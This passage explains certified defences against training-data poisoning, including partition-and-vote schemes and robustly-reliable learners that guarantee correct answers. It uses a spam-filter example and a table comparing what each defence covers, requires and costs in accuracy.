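Levine and Feizi guarantee that poison cannot change an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, no attacker can change the answers of a filter that labels every email legitimate, even though it misses all spam. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) showed when a learner can guarantee a correct answer.

Their learner considers every function in the family that fits the training data well enough that it could be the true one. Suppose every function that labels a new message as spam gets at least 25 of the 1,000 training emails wrong. If the attacker corrupted 24 emails or fewer, the true function gets at most 24 wrong, so it must label the message as legitimate. The learner can therefore answer "legitimate" and guarantee that this is correct if at most 2.4 percent of the emails are corrupted. If functions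 with few errors disagree about the message, the learner gives no guarantee.

Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner can give such guarantees for more inputs than theirs does. The main condition is that some function in the family is always right, which is rarely true of real data. When no function is always right, they give a weaker guarantee that the learner can be wrong only where every function with low error is also wrong.

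An attacker who can't make the filter give a wrong answer may still be able to prevent it from giving a confident one. If he does this to enough messages, he makes the filter useless without making any guaranteed answer wrong, which may be all an untargeted attacker wants.

### Paying for a guarantee

| Defence | Attackers it covers | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy check on clean examples | Untargeted, if the damage is large enough to measure | Trusted examples of everything that matters | No accuracy, but the poison is still in the data |
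| Outlier filter with a certified bound | Untargeted | A convex loss and a filter the attacker can't shift much | Some unusual clean examples |
| Splitting and voting | Untargeted, targeted and most backdoors | Very few poisoned examples | About 3 points of accuracy on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10 |
| Guaranteed correct answers | Untargeted and targeted | A family that contains a perfect rule | No guarantee for some inputs |

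The estimates of how much voting lowers accuracy are rough, because they come from comparing Levine and Feizi's results with the clean accuracy of different networks in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

For a developer who only fears untargeted attacks, voting on CIFAR-10 isn't worth the lost accuracy. It lowers accuracy by about 25 points even when there is no attack, almost twice the drop that gradient canceling caused in ResNet-18, and it tolerates nine poisoned images, while gradient canceling used 1,500. Checking accuracy and keeping a backup of an older model would sacrifice less accuracy, although they provide no proof of protection against attacks that nobody has tried.

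An accuracy check is nearly useless against a targeted attacker, so a guarantee for each input is more valuable there. The developer could avoid the lower accuracy on most inputs by using an ordinary model for them and turning to the voting models only when a single mistake would be serious. A large lead in the vote would then be evidence that a handful of poisoned examples did not decide the answer.
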